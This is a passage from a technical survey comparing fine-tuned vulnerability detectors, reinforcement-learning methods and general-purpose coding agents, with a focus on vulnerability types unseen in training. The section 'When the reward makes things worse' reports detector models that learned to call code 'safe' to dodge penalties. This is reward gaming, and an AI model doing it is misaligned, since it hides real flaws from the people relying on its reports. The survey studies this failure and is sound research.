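In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, by imitation. They started with 12,967 samples, about half of them vulnerable. These included 2,562 Python functions covering 18 vulnerability types and 9,233 C and C++ functions covering 31. The rest were longer C and C++ samples that span several functions. The safe samples included ordinary functions as well as patched ones, because an earlier version trained with only patched code as safe samples had learned shortcuts.

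The training had four steps:

1. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analysed each sample eight times.
2. The researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer.
3. Where every attempt failed, they gave the teachers extra rules and tried again. They wrote 73 rules for 19 types. One of them says to check both the lower and upper bounds of an array index, which is what `read_item` fails to do. This step added about 30% more usable data.
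4. They trained the small model on the full analyses, without showing it the rules, and then on shorter summaries of them.

The Python test had 142 functions covering 24 types, six of them unseen. The C and C++ test had 1,282 functions covering 45 types, 14 of them unseen. A third test used 5,809 Java samples from Juliet, although the training data contained no Java. These are the F1 scores:

| Version | Python, all types | Python, unseen | C, all types | C, unseen | Java |
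|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Trained without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| "Base" | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

Without reasoning, the model's F1 score was 30 points lower on unseen types than on all types in Python, and 10 points lower in C (relative drops of 37.6% and 12.9%). These drops understate the gap between seen and unseen types, because the "all types" scores include the unseen ones. If a quarter of the Python samples were of unseen types, this version would have scored about 0.90 on the seen ones.

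VulnLLM-R did worse on familiar types than the version trained on labels without reasoning. That version scored 7 points higher in Python and 5 points higher in C on the full test set, even though the set includes unseen types. On unseen types alone, VulnLLM-R was ahead by 22 points in Python and 9 in C.

Part of the label-only version's drop may come from naming new types incorrectly. The models had to give a CWE number as well as a verdict, and Nie and colleagues scored them on whether the CWE was correct. A model trained to answer with one of 31 numbers could flag an out-of-bounds write but label it an out-of-bounds read, and get no credit. The scores would then overstate the drop for a user who only needed a warning.

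The Python result also rests on very few samples. The test has 71 vulnerable functions for 24 types, or about three per type, so the six unseen types probably have around 18 in total. If a model caught 13 of 18, its true recall could be anywhere from 49% to 88%. The C result is more reliable, with perhaps 160 vulnerable functions of unseen types. But Nie and colleagues give VulnLLM-R's score on C and C++ as 0.737 in this comparison and 0.601 in another, possibly because the second includes the longer samples.

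The paper also describes no step for removing close relatives of the unseen types from the training data. Its separate test on whole projects treated use after free and double free as interchangeable. If some of the 14 unseen types in C were that close to seen ones, a small gap in performance between seen and unseen types would be weaker evidence that the training carries over to new types.

### What was the "base" version?

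Despite its name, the "base" version was also fine-tuned on reasoning. Nie and colleagues trained it on the teachers' raw analyses, including those with wrong answers, and skipped the summaries. They compared VulnLLM-R with the untuned Qwen model on the test set as a whole but not on the unseen types, so this experiment has no untuned control to show whether those types were harder from the start.

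The base version's F1 fell by 14.1% in Python (about 10 points) and 36.9% in C (about 21 points). The label-only version's F1 also fell in both languages, so the unseen types may well be somewhat harder. But VulnLLM-R scored higher on the unseen C types than on the full C test, so the unseen types can't be much harder for every model.

On the same unseen types, VulnLLM-R beat both other versions in both languages, which is the best evidence here that the training made a difference. This result doesn't show that writing out an analysis is enough, because the base version also wrote one and its performance fell more in C than that of the version without reasoning. The quality of the analyses in the training data seems to matter a lot.

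### How VULPO rewards an analysis

Imitation teaches a model to copy good analyses but doesn't score the ones it writes itself. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from BenchVul's, added reinforcement learning to score those too. The figures here come from the paper's May 2026 revision.

They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate filtered analyses by DeepSeek-R1. Then the model wrote eight analyses of each training sample. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each one with the public description of the flaw and its fix, and scored it like this:

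```
reward = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × explanation
```

A correct verdict scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1. Location and explanation each score 0, 0.5 or 1, but count only if the verdict is correct. Badly formatted answers lose 0.2.

Suppose an analysis of `read_item` reports an out-of-bounds read and points to the right line but explains the cause only vaguely. Its reward is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. An analysis that reports SQL injection instead gets −0.4, because it missed the actual flaw.

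Training then compares each reward with the average reward for the same sample. If two of the eight analyses score 0.8 and the other six score −0.4, the average is −0.1. Training makes the first two more likely, with a strength of 0.9, and the other six less likely, with a strength of 0.3. If all eight fail in the same way, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that sample. This is one reason to start with imitation, since the model has to succeed occasionally before rewards can improve it.

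The model gets no reward on a vulnerability type with no training samples, so any improvement on that type must come from habits it learned on other types.

### VULPO's results

Li, Yu and colleagues tested the model on 1,970 C and C++ samples, in vulnerable–patched pairs, along with related code such as the functions that each one calls. The fixes were newer than those in the training data. Recall and the false-positive rate below follow from their results on pairs:

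| Model | Recall | FPR on patched code | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 8.6% | 4.9% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 17.3% | 5.4% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| VULPO-4B | 28.0% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 6.2% |
| VulnLLM-R-7B | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.1% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 2.0% |

Correct pairs minus reversed pairs rose from 3.7 points to 12.0 with imitation and to 16.4 with reinforcement learning. Imitation accounted for about two thirds of the gain. VULPO-4B still missed 72% of the flaws. It got slightly more pairs correct than DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger general-purpose model, but was about four points behind once reversed pairs were subtracted.

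The false-positive rates are lower than they should be, because a verdict on patched code counts as wrong only if the model reports the flaw that the patch fixed. A model could report a different, imaginary flaw in every patched function and still have a false-positive rate of zero.

VulnLLM-R did worse on this test than the untuned Qwen3-4B, and it was barely more likely to report a flaw in vulnerable code than in the patched version. It had probably seen most of the vulnerability types in training, because the test set draws partly on PrimeVul, one of its training sources. The low score may partly reflect stricter scoring, which requires the right explanation, and differences in the prompt and surrounding code. Still, VulnLLM-R transferred well to new types in its developers' test but failed on another team's test, where most types were probably familiar.

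Li, Yu and colleagues also compared recall by type. All the models did fairly well on unchecked buffer copies (CWE-120) and integer overflow, which tend to involve recognisable code. VULPO-4B had the highest recall on use after free, double free and race conditions, where a detector has to follow events across several parts of a program. Every model did poorly on improper access control (CWE-284), which the agents in *DREA* also failed on. These results don't compare types seen in training with unseen ones.

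The researchers' "out-of-distribution" test doesn't measure whether training carries over to new types either. Its 31 pairs come from CVEs whose fixes are newer than every compared model's training data. VULPO-4B again did better than several much larger models, so it's unlikely that it had only memorised known flaws. But, as in PatchCon's test on later flaws, the researchers didn't select these CVEs for having new types. The sample is also so small that if a model got seven of the 31 pairs right, its true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

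*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX-style training, which also combines imitation with reinforcement learning. But its detector is told which CWE to check for, which is easier than detecting a flaw of an unknown type.

### When the reward makes things worse

Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on VulnLLM-R. They gave the highest reward for a correct verdict with the correct vulnerability type and a lower reward for a correct verdict alone. The model then missed many more flaws. The researchers suspect that it learned to answer "safe" as an easy way to avoid penalties, because that verdict requires no type, while "vulnerable" gets the full reward only with the right CWE number.

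Li, Yu and colleagues' model also ended up calling everything safe when they rewarded it only for naming the correct type. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model performed worse than it did after imitation training. VULPO counters the drift toward calling everything safe by giving more weight to vulnerable samples and to samples the model usually gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning can hurt performance on unseen types, though the direct evidence comes from a different task. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to sort security alerts from a simulated company network. After ordinary supervised training, the model wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about real attacks of unseen types. Reinforcement learning raised that to between 43% and 86% in six separate runs, whereas a second round of supervised training lowered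 it to 13%. The result may not carry over to source code, but it is a good reason not to trust a detector trained with reinforcement learning until it has been tested on held-out types.

### Evidence from models that write code

Two studies did hold out vulnerability types, but they studied models that write code rather than check it. Writing safe code is easier in one way, because a model can usually make its code safer by adding safety checks everywhere, while a detector that flags all code as vulnerable can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

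In *SecPI*, from April 2026, Wang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B to consider possible flaws before writing code. They trained it on one of their two clusters, injection or memory safety, and tested it on the other. After training on injection, the share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose by 8.9 points on memory-safety tasks, and the share of working programs that were secure rose by 26.0 points. After training on memory safety, the same measures rose by 24.8 and 39.3 points on injection tasks.

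It isn't clear which gain belongs to which measure, because the two rows in the published results may be swapped. The share of working programs that are secure can't be lower than the share of all programs that both work and are secure, but in the results it is lower in both directions. The abstract also gives one gain as 9.9 points, while the results give it as 8.9.

The four gains may not come from knowledge of one type helping with another. When Wang and colleagues used the same method on programming problems with no particular security risk, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for security-related problems. The model may mostly have learned to think about security at all. Before training, 45.5% of its analyses contained a security-related word, and afterwards all of them did. A detector is already told to look for flaws, so it has less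 to gain from learning this.

*Tree-like Self-Play*, the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, presented in mid-2026, doesn't train models to write out reasoning. It marks places in secure code where a model might make a dangerous choice, such as `strcpy` instead of `strncpy`. The model continues the code from each of these places, and training teaches it to prefer the secure original to its own version. The researchers trained on 110 types and counted vulnerabilities in code written for a test with 40 types that they describe as unseen:

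| Model | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on secure code nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities for one model and raised it by half for another, but lowered it for CodeLlama. The increase may not be specific to new types, because fine-tuning also raised the number for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 106 to 140 in a test that didn't hold out any types. Self-play avoided the increase. The two Qwen models had four and five fewer vulnerabilities with self-play than without tuning, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

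It is also unclear what the test consisted of, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as 150 samples from DiverseVul and in another as the standard benchmark for CodeQL, a code-scanning tool.

### Could the reasoning reveal the unseen types?

Each training label contains one vulnerability type, but the analysis that goes with it can mention several. Before deciding that a function has an out-of-bounds read, a teacher model might explain why it has no use after free. An example analysis in the VulnLLM-R paper rules out null pointers, buffer errors and use after free in turn. If the training analyses often do this, a type can be absent from the labels and still appear hundreds of times in the analyses.

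The teachers and the small model had almost certainly learned something about these types already. Imitation might therefore work by passing on information about unseen types from the teachers, or by getting the small model to use what it had already learned. Either could make for a better detector, but neither would mean that the model had learned to detect a new type from its training on old ones. To check, an experimenter could remove every analysis that mentions the held-out types by name or CWE number, then train the model again.

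SecPI has the same weakness, because its teacher was told to list the flaws that might apply to each problem. Dropping the problems that have labels from both clusters doesn't fix this, since the teacher could still discuss a type outside a problem's labels.

### Right verdict, wrong explanation

A convincing analysis can also be false. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared two ways to produce analyses for a small model to imitate. In one, the teacher model sees only the code, and the researchers discard its failed analyses. In the other, the teacher also sees the correct answer and the fix, and writes an analysis that leads to them. The first worked better. A teacher that knows the answer tends to justify it with details that it couldn't have learned from the code alone, and the small model learns to invent such details.

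This might help explain why the models in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* gained so little from written reasoning, since their teacher also had the answers. The rules that Nie and colleagues gave their teachers are a milder form of the same help.

Li, Yu and colleagues measured how often a right verdict comes with a wrong explanation. They examined 6,560 analyses of vulnerable code produced by DeepSeek-R1, a teacher model for both VulnLLM-R and VULPO. It called the code vulnerable in 5,527 analyses (84%) but named the right type in only 1,907, and 14.3% of those still gave the wrong cause. In about 270 others, the cause was right but the CWE number was wrong. Altogether, about 29% of the 6,560 analyses identified the real flaw.

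## Do general-purpose models and agents cover types that specialised detectors miss?

In the largest comparison on whole projects, general-purpose agents found more flaws than tools built for particular vulnerability types, on all eight types tested. The comparison left out fine-tuned detectors, so it is only indirect evidence about them. General-purpose models are uneven across types too, and some catch flaws mainly by flagging nearly everything.

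### Eleven tools on whole projects

An agent is a language model that can search files, run commands and choose what to inspect next. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 265 known flaws from real C, C++ and Java projects. It compared them with five specialised tools that use language models and four static analysers, which apply rules written by experts. The study dates from January 2026, but these figures come from a later revision.

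Each of the five specialised tools uses a general model without fine-tuning, inside a fixed procedure. IRIS, for example, asks a model which functions in a Java project take in untrusted data and which could do harm with it, then uses CodeQL, a static analyser, to trace paths between them. The researchers left out LLMxCPG, the fine-tuned system from Lekssays and colleagues, because it needs local fine-tuning and would have been hard to adapt.

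Each cell below gives recall, then precision, in percent. The last two columns show whichever tool had the highest recall on that type:

| Type | Flaws | Codex | Claude Code | Best specialised tool | Best static analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (CWE-401) | 50 | 68 / 42 | 80 / 40 | 0 | 6 / 14 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 25 | 40 / 45 | 36 / 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pointer (CWE-476) | 35 | 63 / 37 | 46 / 17 | 6 / 4 | 34 / 1 |
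| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 49 | 76 / 59 | 90 / 37 | 49 / 6 | 33 / 8 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 11 | 18 / 40 | 45 / 42 | 18 / 6 | 18 / 40 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 28 | 50 / 37 | 64 / 17 | 39 / 7 | 4 / 9 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 17 | 41 / 64 | 88 / 39 | 35 / 3 | 12 / 13 |
| Unreleased resource (CWE-772) | 50 | 78 / 52 | 90 / 42 | 66 / 20 | 10 / 50 |

Overall, Codex found 62% of the flaws and Claude Code found 72%. The precision figures are rough because the researchers counted a warning as false if it involved a file with a known flaw but didn't match that flaw. A real flaw that nobody had labelled would therefore count as a false alarm.

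The agents also did better on some types than on others. Claude Code caught 90% of path traversal flaws but only 36% of use-after-free flaws. Type may not fully explain these differences, because the first three types come from C and C++ projects and the rest from Java. The flaws the agents missed also tended to be in larger files.

IRIS follows a fixed procedure, which seems to have limited how much it gained from a better model. On the four injection and path-traversal types, it found 43 of 105 flaws with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, although it also raised far fewer warnings with the newer model. Codex, also running GPT-5.4, found 60 of the flaws with 117 warnings, compared with 443 for IRIS.

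The specialised tools still added some coverage. INFERROI, which looks only for unreleased resources, caught 66% of them, not far behind Codex. INFERROI and IRIS were also less affected by file size, because they work on compact summaries of the code. The static analysers found very little that the other tools missed.

### False alarms on current code

Li, Jiang and colleagues then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 9 (20%) were false. Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 (79%) were false. For the specialised tools and static analysers, the share of false warnings ranged from 77% to 100% in each language.

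Codex also labelled the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They checked up to five "true" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project. This should have covered all 44 of Codex's own warnings, so bias towards them probably doesn't explain its low rate.

Codex made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code, so it may have done more checking before reporting. But nobody knows how many flaws the 24 projects contain, so Codex could have missed many of them. In the test on known flaws, it had lower recall than Claude Code.

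### MultiVer against tuned models

Rajan (2026) compared MultiVer, an untuned system, with fine-tuned models. It runs four checkers on each piece of Python code, covering security, correctness, performance and style, and uses Claude Opus 4.5 for the harder analysis. MultiVer flags the code if either the security or the correctness checker reports a problem.

The test came from PyVul, a dataset of real Python vulnerabilities and their fixes. The recall and precision below are Rajan's, and the false-positive rates follow from them if half the samples are vulnerable:

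| System | Recall | Precision | FPR on patched code | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 61.1% | 50.8% | 59% | +2 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned | 81.3% | 63.9% | 46% | +35 |
| CodeQwen, untuned | 66.9% | 57.4% | 50% | +17 |
| CodeQwen, tuned | 75.3% | 60.1% | 50% | +25 |
| GPT-4, untuned | 33.3% | 65.8% | 17% | +16 |
| MultiVer | 82.7% | 48.8% | 85% | −2 |

The paper's main result is that MultiVer beat the tuned GPT-3.5 on recall without any training. The margin is 1.4 points, or between one and two flaws on a test with 100 vulnerable samples. Rajan copied the tuned models' figures from the PyVul paper but ran MultiVer on only 202 of that paper's 300 samples, so the two systems were not tested on exactly the same set.

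MultiVer also flagged 85% of the patched code, slightly more than the percentage of vulnerable code it flagged. Its F1 was 61.4%, lower than the 66% it would have scored by flagging all 202 samples. So on this test it couldn't tell vulnerable code from patched code, while the much older GPT-3.5 could do so fairly well after fine-tuning.

Changing how MultiVer combines its checkers didn't help. A weighted vote lowered recall to 37.7% and the false-positive rate to 35.3%, which is again close to guessing. Rajan argues that a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm, which is often true, but a system that flags vulnerable and fixed code at the same rate doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

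The tuned models had probably trained on other samples from PyVul, and Rajan withheld no vulnerability types, so the comparison doesn't show which system would do better on new types.

### How uneven are general models?

Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026), in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, looked at three kinds of software: Android apps, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and code for internet-connected devices (IoT). They ran Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 on four datasets, first asking whether the code was vulnerable and then scoring whether the model named the right type:

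| Test set | Qwen, flagged | Llama, flagged | Qwen, right type | Llama, right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVDAndro (Android) | 20% | 35% | 23% | 22% |
| Vulcorpus (Android) | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| IR-Fuzz (smart contracts) | 97% | 99% | 56% | 86% |
| IoTvulCode (IoT) | 67% | 95% | 24% | 17% |

They conclude that no model is best across all the uses. For example, Llama was much better at naming flaws in smart contracts but worse than Qwen on IoT code.

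The high detection rates mean little, because the tests seem to have had little or no safe code. Vulcorpus contains only vulnerable samples. IoTvulCode has about 480,000 safe samples and 66,000 vulnerable ones, and the test used 66,699 samples, which matches the number of vulnerable ones. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100% on a test with only vulnerable samples. The rates on LVDAndro may be low because many of its samples are shorter than a line of code.

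The models are also old. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the nine other models, which Kouliaridis and colleagues tested only on Vulcorpus, are older still. Results for some of those nine varied widely by vulnerability type. Llama 2 and two versions of Zephyr caught all ten samples of insecure communication but none of the ten samples of improper credential use. GPT-4 caught all ten of the credential samples, and Code Llama caught nine.

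*ZeroFalse* (October 2025), which uses language models to check a static analyser's alerts, similarly reports that small models scored near zero on some CWE types where the strongest models scored high. If this holds more widely, small fine-tuned detectors could miss some types because their base models are small, and not because of the fine-tuning. Testing the same base models without fine-tuning on those types would show which explanation is right.

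### Supplying knowledge of a type without retraining

A fine-tuned detector needs new labelled examples to learn a new type. A general model can instead get the information in its prompt, through a method called retrieval:

1. Engineers collect written knowledge, such as descriptions of flaw types, past fixes and lists of risky functions.
2. When new code arrives, a search program picks the entries that seem most relevant to it.
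3. The program adds those entries to the prompt, next to the code.

The model's parameters stay the same, so adding a document could be enough to cover another vulnerability type. For `read_item`, a useful document might be the rule about array bounds that Nie and colleagues gave their teacher models. Such a rule, called a security specification, states what safe code has to do, so it can apply to code that looks nothing like past examples.

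Li, Jiang and colleagues studied the C and C++ flaws that two agents missed. They traced about 90% of each agent's misses to two causes: the agent didn't recognise a project's own functions, or it never examined the relevant calls to them. In one case, both agents missed a Linux function that allocated a message with `nlmsg_new` and returned without freeing it. The file was more than 17,000 lines long, and neither agent had recognised `nlmsg_new` as an allocation function.

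The researchers then gave four tools a complete list of each project's functions for allocating and freeing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks:

| Tool | Recall, no list | Recall, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| RepoAudit (specialised) | 0% | 48% |
| CodeQL (static analyser) | 6% | 56% |

These are large gains without any retraining. But the experiment used perfect lists, which a user would have to write or get a model to infer. It also covered only one vulnerability type, and the researchers report the gains in recall but not the false alarms that came with them.

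*VulInstruct* is the main test of written specifications by vulnerability type. Its recall was 38.4% on common CWE types and 28.8% on rare ones. This 9.6-point drop is smaller than that of many fine-tuned detectors, but the types were rare rather than unseen. Rajan puts VulInstruct's overall F1 at 45%. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched samples, that would mean a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, not far below its recall.

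Retrieval can also make a model flag less code without making it more accurate. When Rajan turned retrieval off in MultiVer, recall rose from 82.7% to 92.0% and the false-positive rate rose from 85.0% to 94.1%. Retrieval had lowered both by about nine points, much as raising the decision threshold would.

Retrieval can also supply the answer directly. Kouliaridis and colleagues found that it raised Code Llama's score on vulnerable third-party libraries from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but the documents they supplied included the CVE entries for those same libraries. That's a sensible way to build a tool, since the task requires a list of known vulnerable libraries, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to detect a vulnerability type. On the other nine categories, where the documents included explained examples of each type, Code Llama's score rose from 78 out of 90 (87%) to 42 out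 of 45 (93%).

### The frontier models of autumn 2026

Most of the models above are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Plenty of evidence shows that the newest models find real flaws, but little of it includes recall and false alarms for each vulnerability type.

In a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla makes the boldest claim, that it has found no category of flaw that humans can find and Claude Mythos Preview can't. It credits the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. If Mozilla is right, the model lacks the blind spots of detectors trained on a single type. But this is one project's judgement, and it covers only whether the model can find each type of flaw at least once. The model could still miss most flaws of several types.

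Collinear AI (2026), a company that builds tests for AI agents, launched CWE-bench in September with 100 tasks covering 54 weakness types. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 47% of the tasks, and 18 tasks were not completed by any model. The benchmark scores repairs, so a model can find the flaw and still fail the task. It averaged fewer than two tasks per type, so its results reveal little about any single type. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a version with broader coverage in November.

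One task resembles the problem of unseen types on a small scale. It involved a flaw in how a program cancels access tokens. Three of four leading agents blocked the publicly known ways to trigger the flaw but missed a new way that the test's designers had added.

Models can score higher on public flaws by remembering them or their fixes. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the security company Endor Labs removed 63 solutions from its coding test because the model had recalled the published fix. The 265 flaws in the project-scale study were also public. Li, Jiang and colleagues found no sign in the agents' logs that the agents had relied on known CVE records or patches, but a model can use what it remembers without writing it down.

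Strong models also find different issues in the same code. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the security company Echo, which ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 possible issues remained. One issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and the other 100 each appeared in only one. On average, each model found about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%.

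Other tests had similar results. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers a vendor's report on AI security tools. In Japan AISI's *AI Experiment Notes*, three widely available models found different flaws in the same software.

None of these results shows that each model is good at different types, because the same model can find different flaws each time it runs. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught up to a quarter of the flaws in single C functions, with many false alarms and inconsistent results between runs. Three runs of one model might overlap almost as little as single runs of three different models. Echo could check this by repeating its test with three runs of each model and comparing the overlap between runs of the same model with the overlap between different models.

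An experimenter who wants results by type also has to decide what counts as naming the type correctly. Appen's *Security Benchmark* gives the example of a web template flaw that an expert could reasonably label either CWE-94 or CWE-1336, so it accepts any answer from the right family. This is sensible, but it would also hide confusion between closely related types, such as out-of-bounds reads and writes.

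### When is a small tuned detector the better choice?

Cost is the clearest reason to use a specialised detector. MultiVer costs $0.46 and takes 55 seconds per sample, so running it on all 235,768 functions in PrimeVul would cost about $108,000. A detector built on CodeBERT can score the same functions on a single computer for very little.

Agents are cheaper than MultiVer for a whole project because they choose which files to read. On average, Codex cost $5.38 and took 15 minutes per project, while Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. In Echo's test, costs ranged from $22 for GLM-5.3 to $303 for Mythos. Those sums are small for an occasional audit but could add up for a team checking every code change. The agents also don't examine everything, and Cloudflare warns that a general coding agent fills its context window, the text it can handle at once, after covering only a small part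 of a real repository.

Privacy is a weaker reason to use a fine-tuned detector than it used to be. A company that can't send its code to an outside provider can run a small detector on its own machines, but it can now also run an open-weight general model there if it has the hardware.

A tuned detector can also be the right choice when the types are few and known in advance. Al Atiiq and colleagues trained one for use-after-free flaws that caught 84% of them with a false-positive rate of 14%. That result isn't comparable with the 40% and 36% that the two agents caught in the project-scale study, because the agents had to find the flaws in entire projects, while the detector only had to separate single flawed functions from unrelated safe ones. Still, a team with many labelled examples from its own code could reasonably train such a detector and test it on vulnerable–patched pairs from the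 same code.

However, a detector with a narrow target can still raise many false alarms. INFERROI looks for one kind of flaw, and 96% of the warnings the researchers sampled from it on current projects were false. Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily make a detector's target narrow. VulnLLM-R did well on unseen types in its developers' own test, though it did poorly on another team's test.

A team can use both kinds of tool, but it is safer to run them separately. If a general model checks only the code that a tuned detector flags, the pair can't catch any flaw the detector misses. The hypothetical detector from earlier, with a recall of 30% on unseen types, would miss 70% of those flaws, and the general model would never check them. The team can instead run the detector on every change to find its known types and run an agent over the whole project, with a second model to check the agent's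 warnings.
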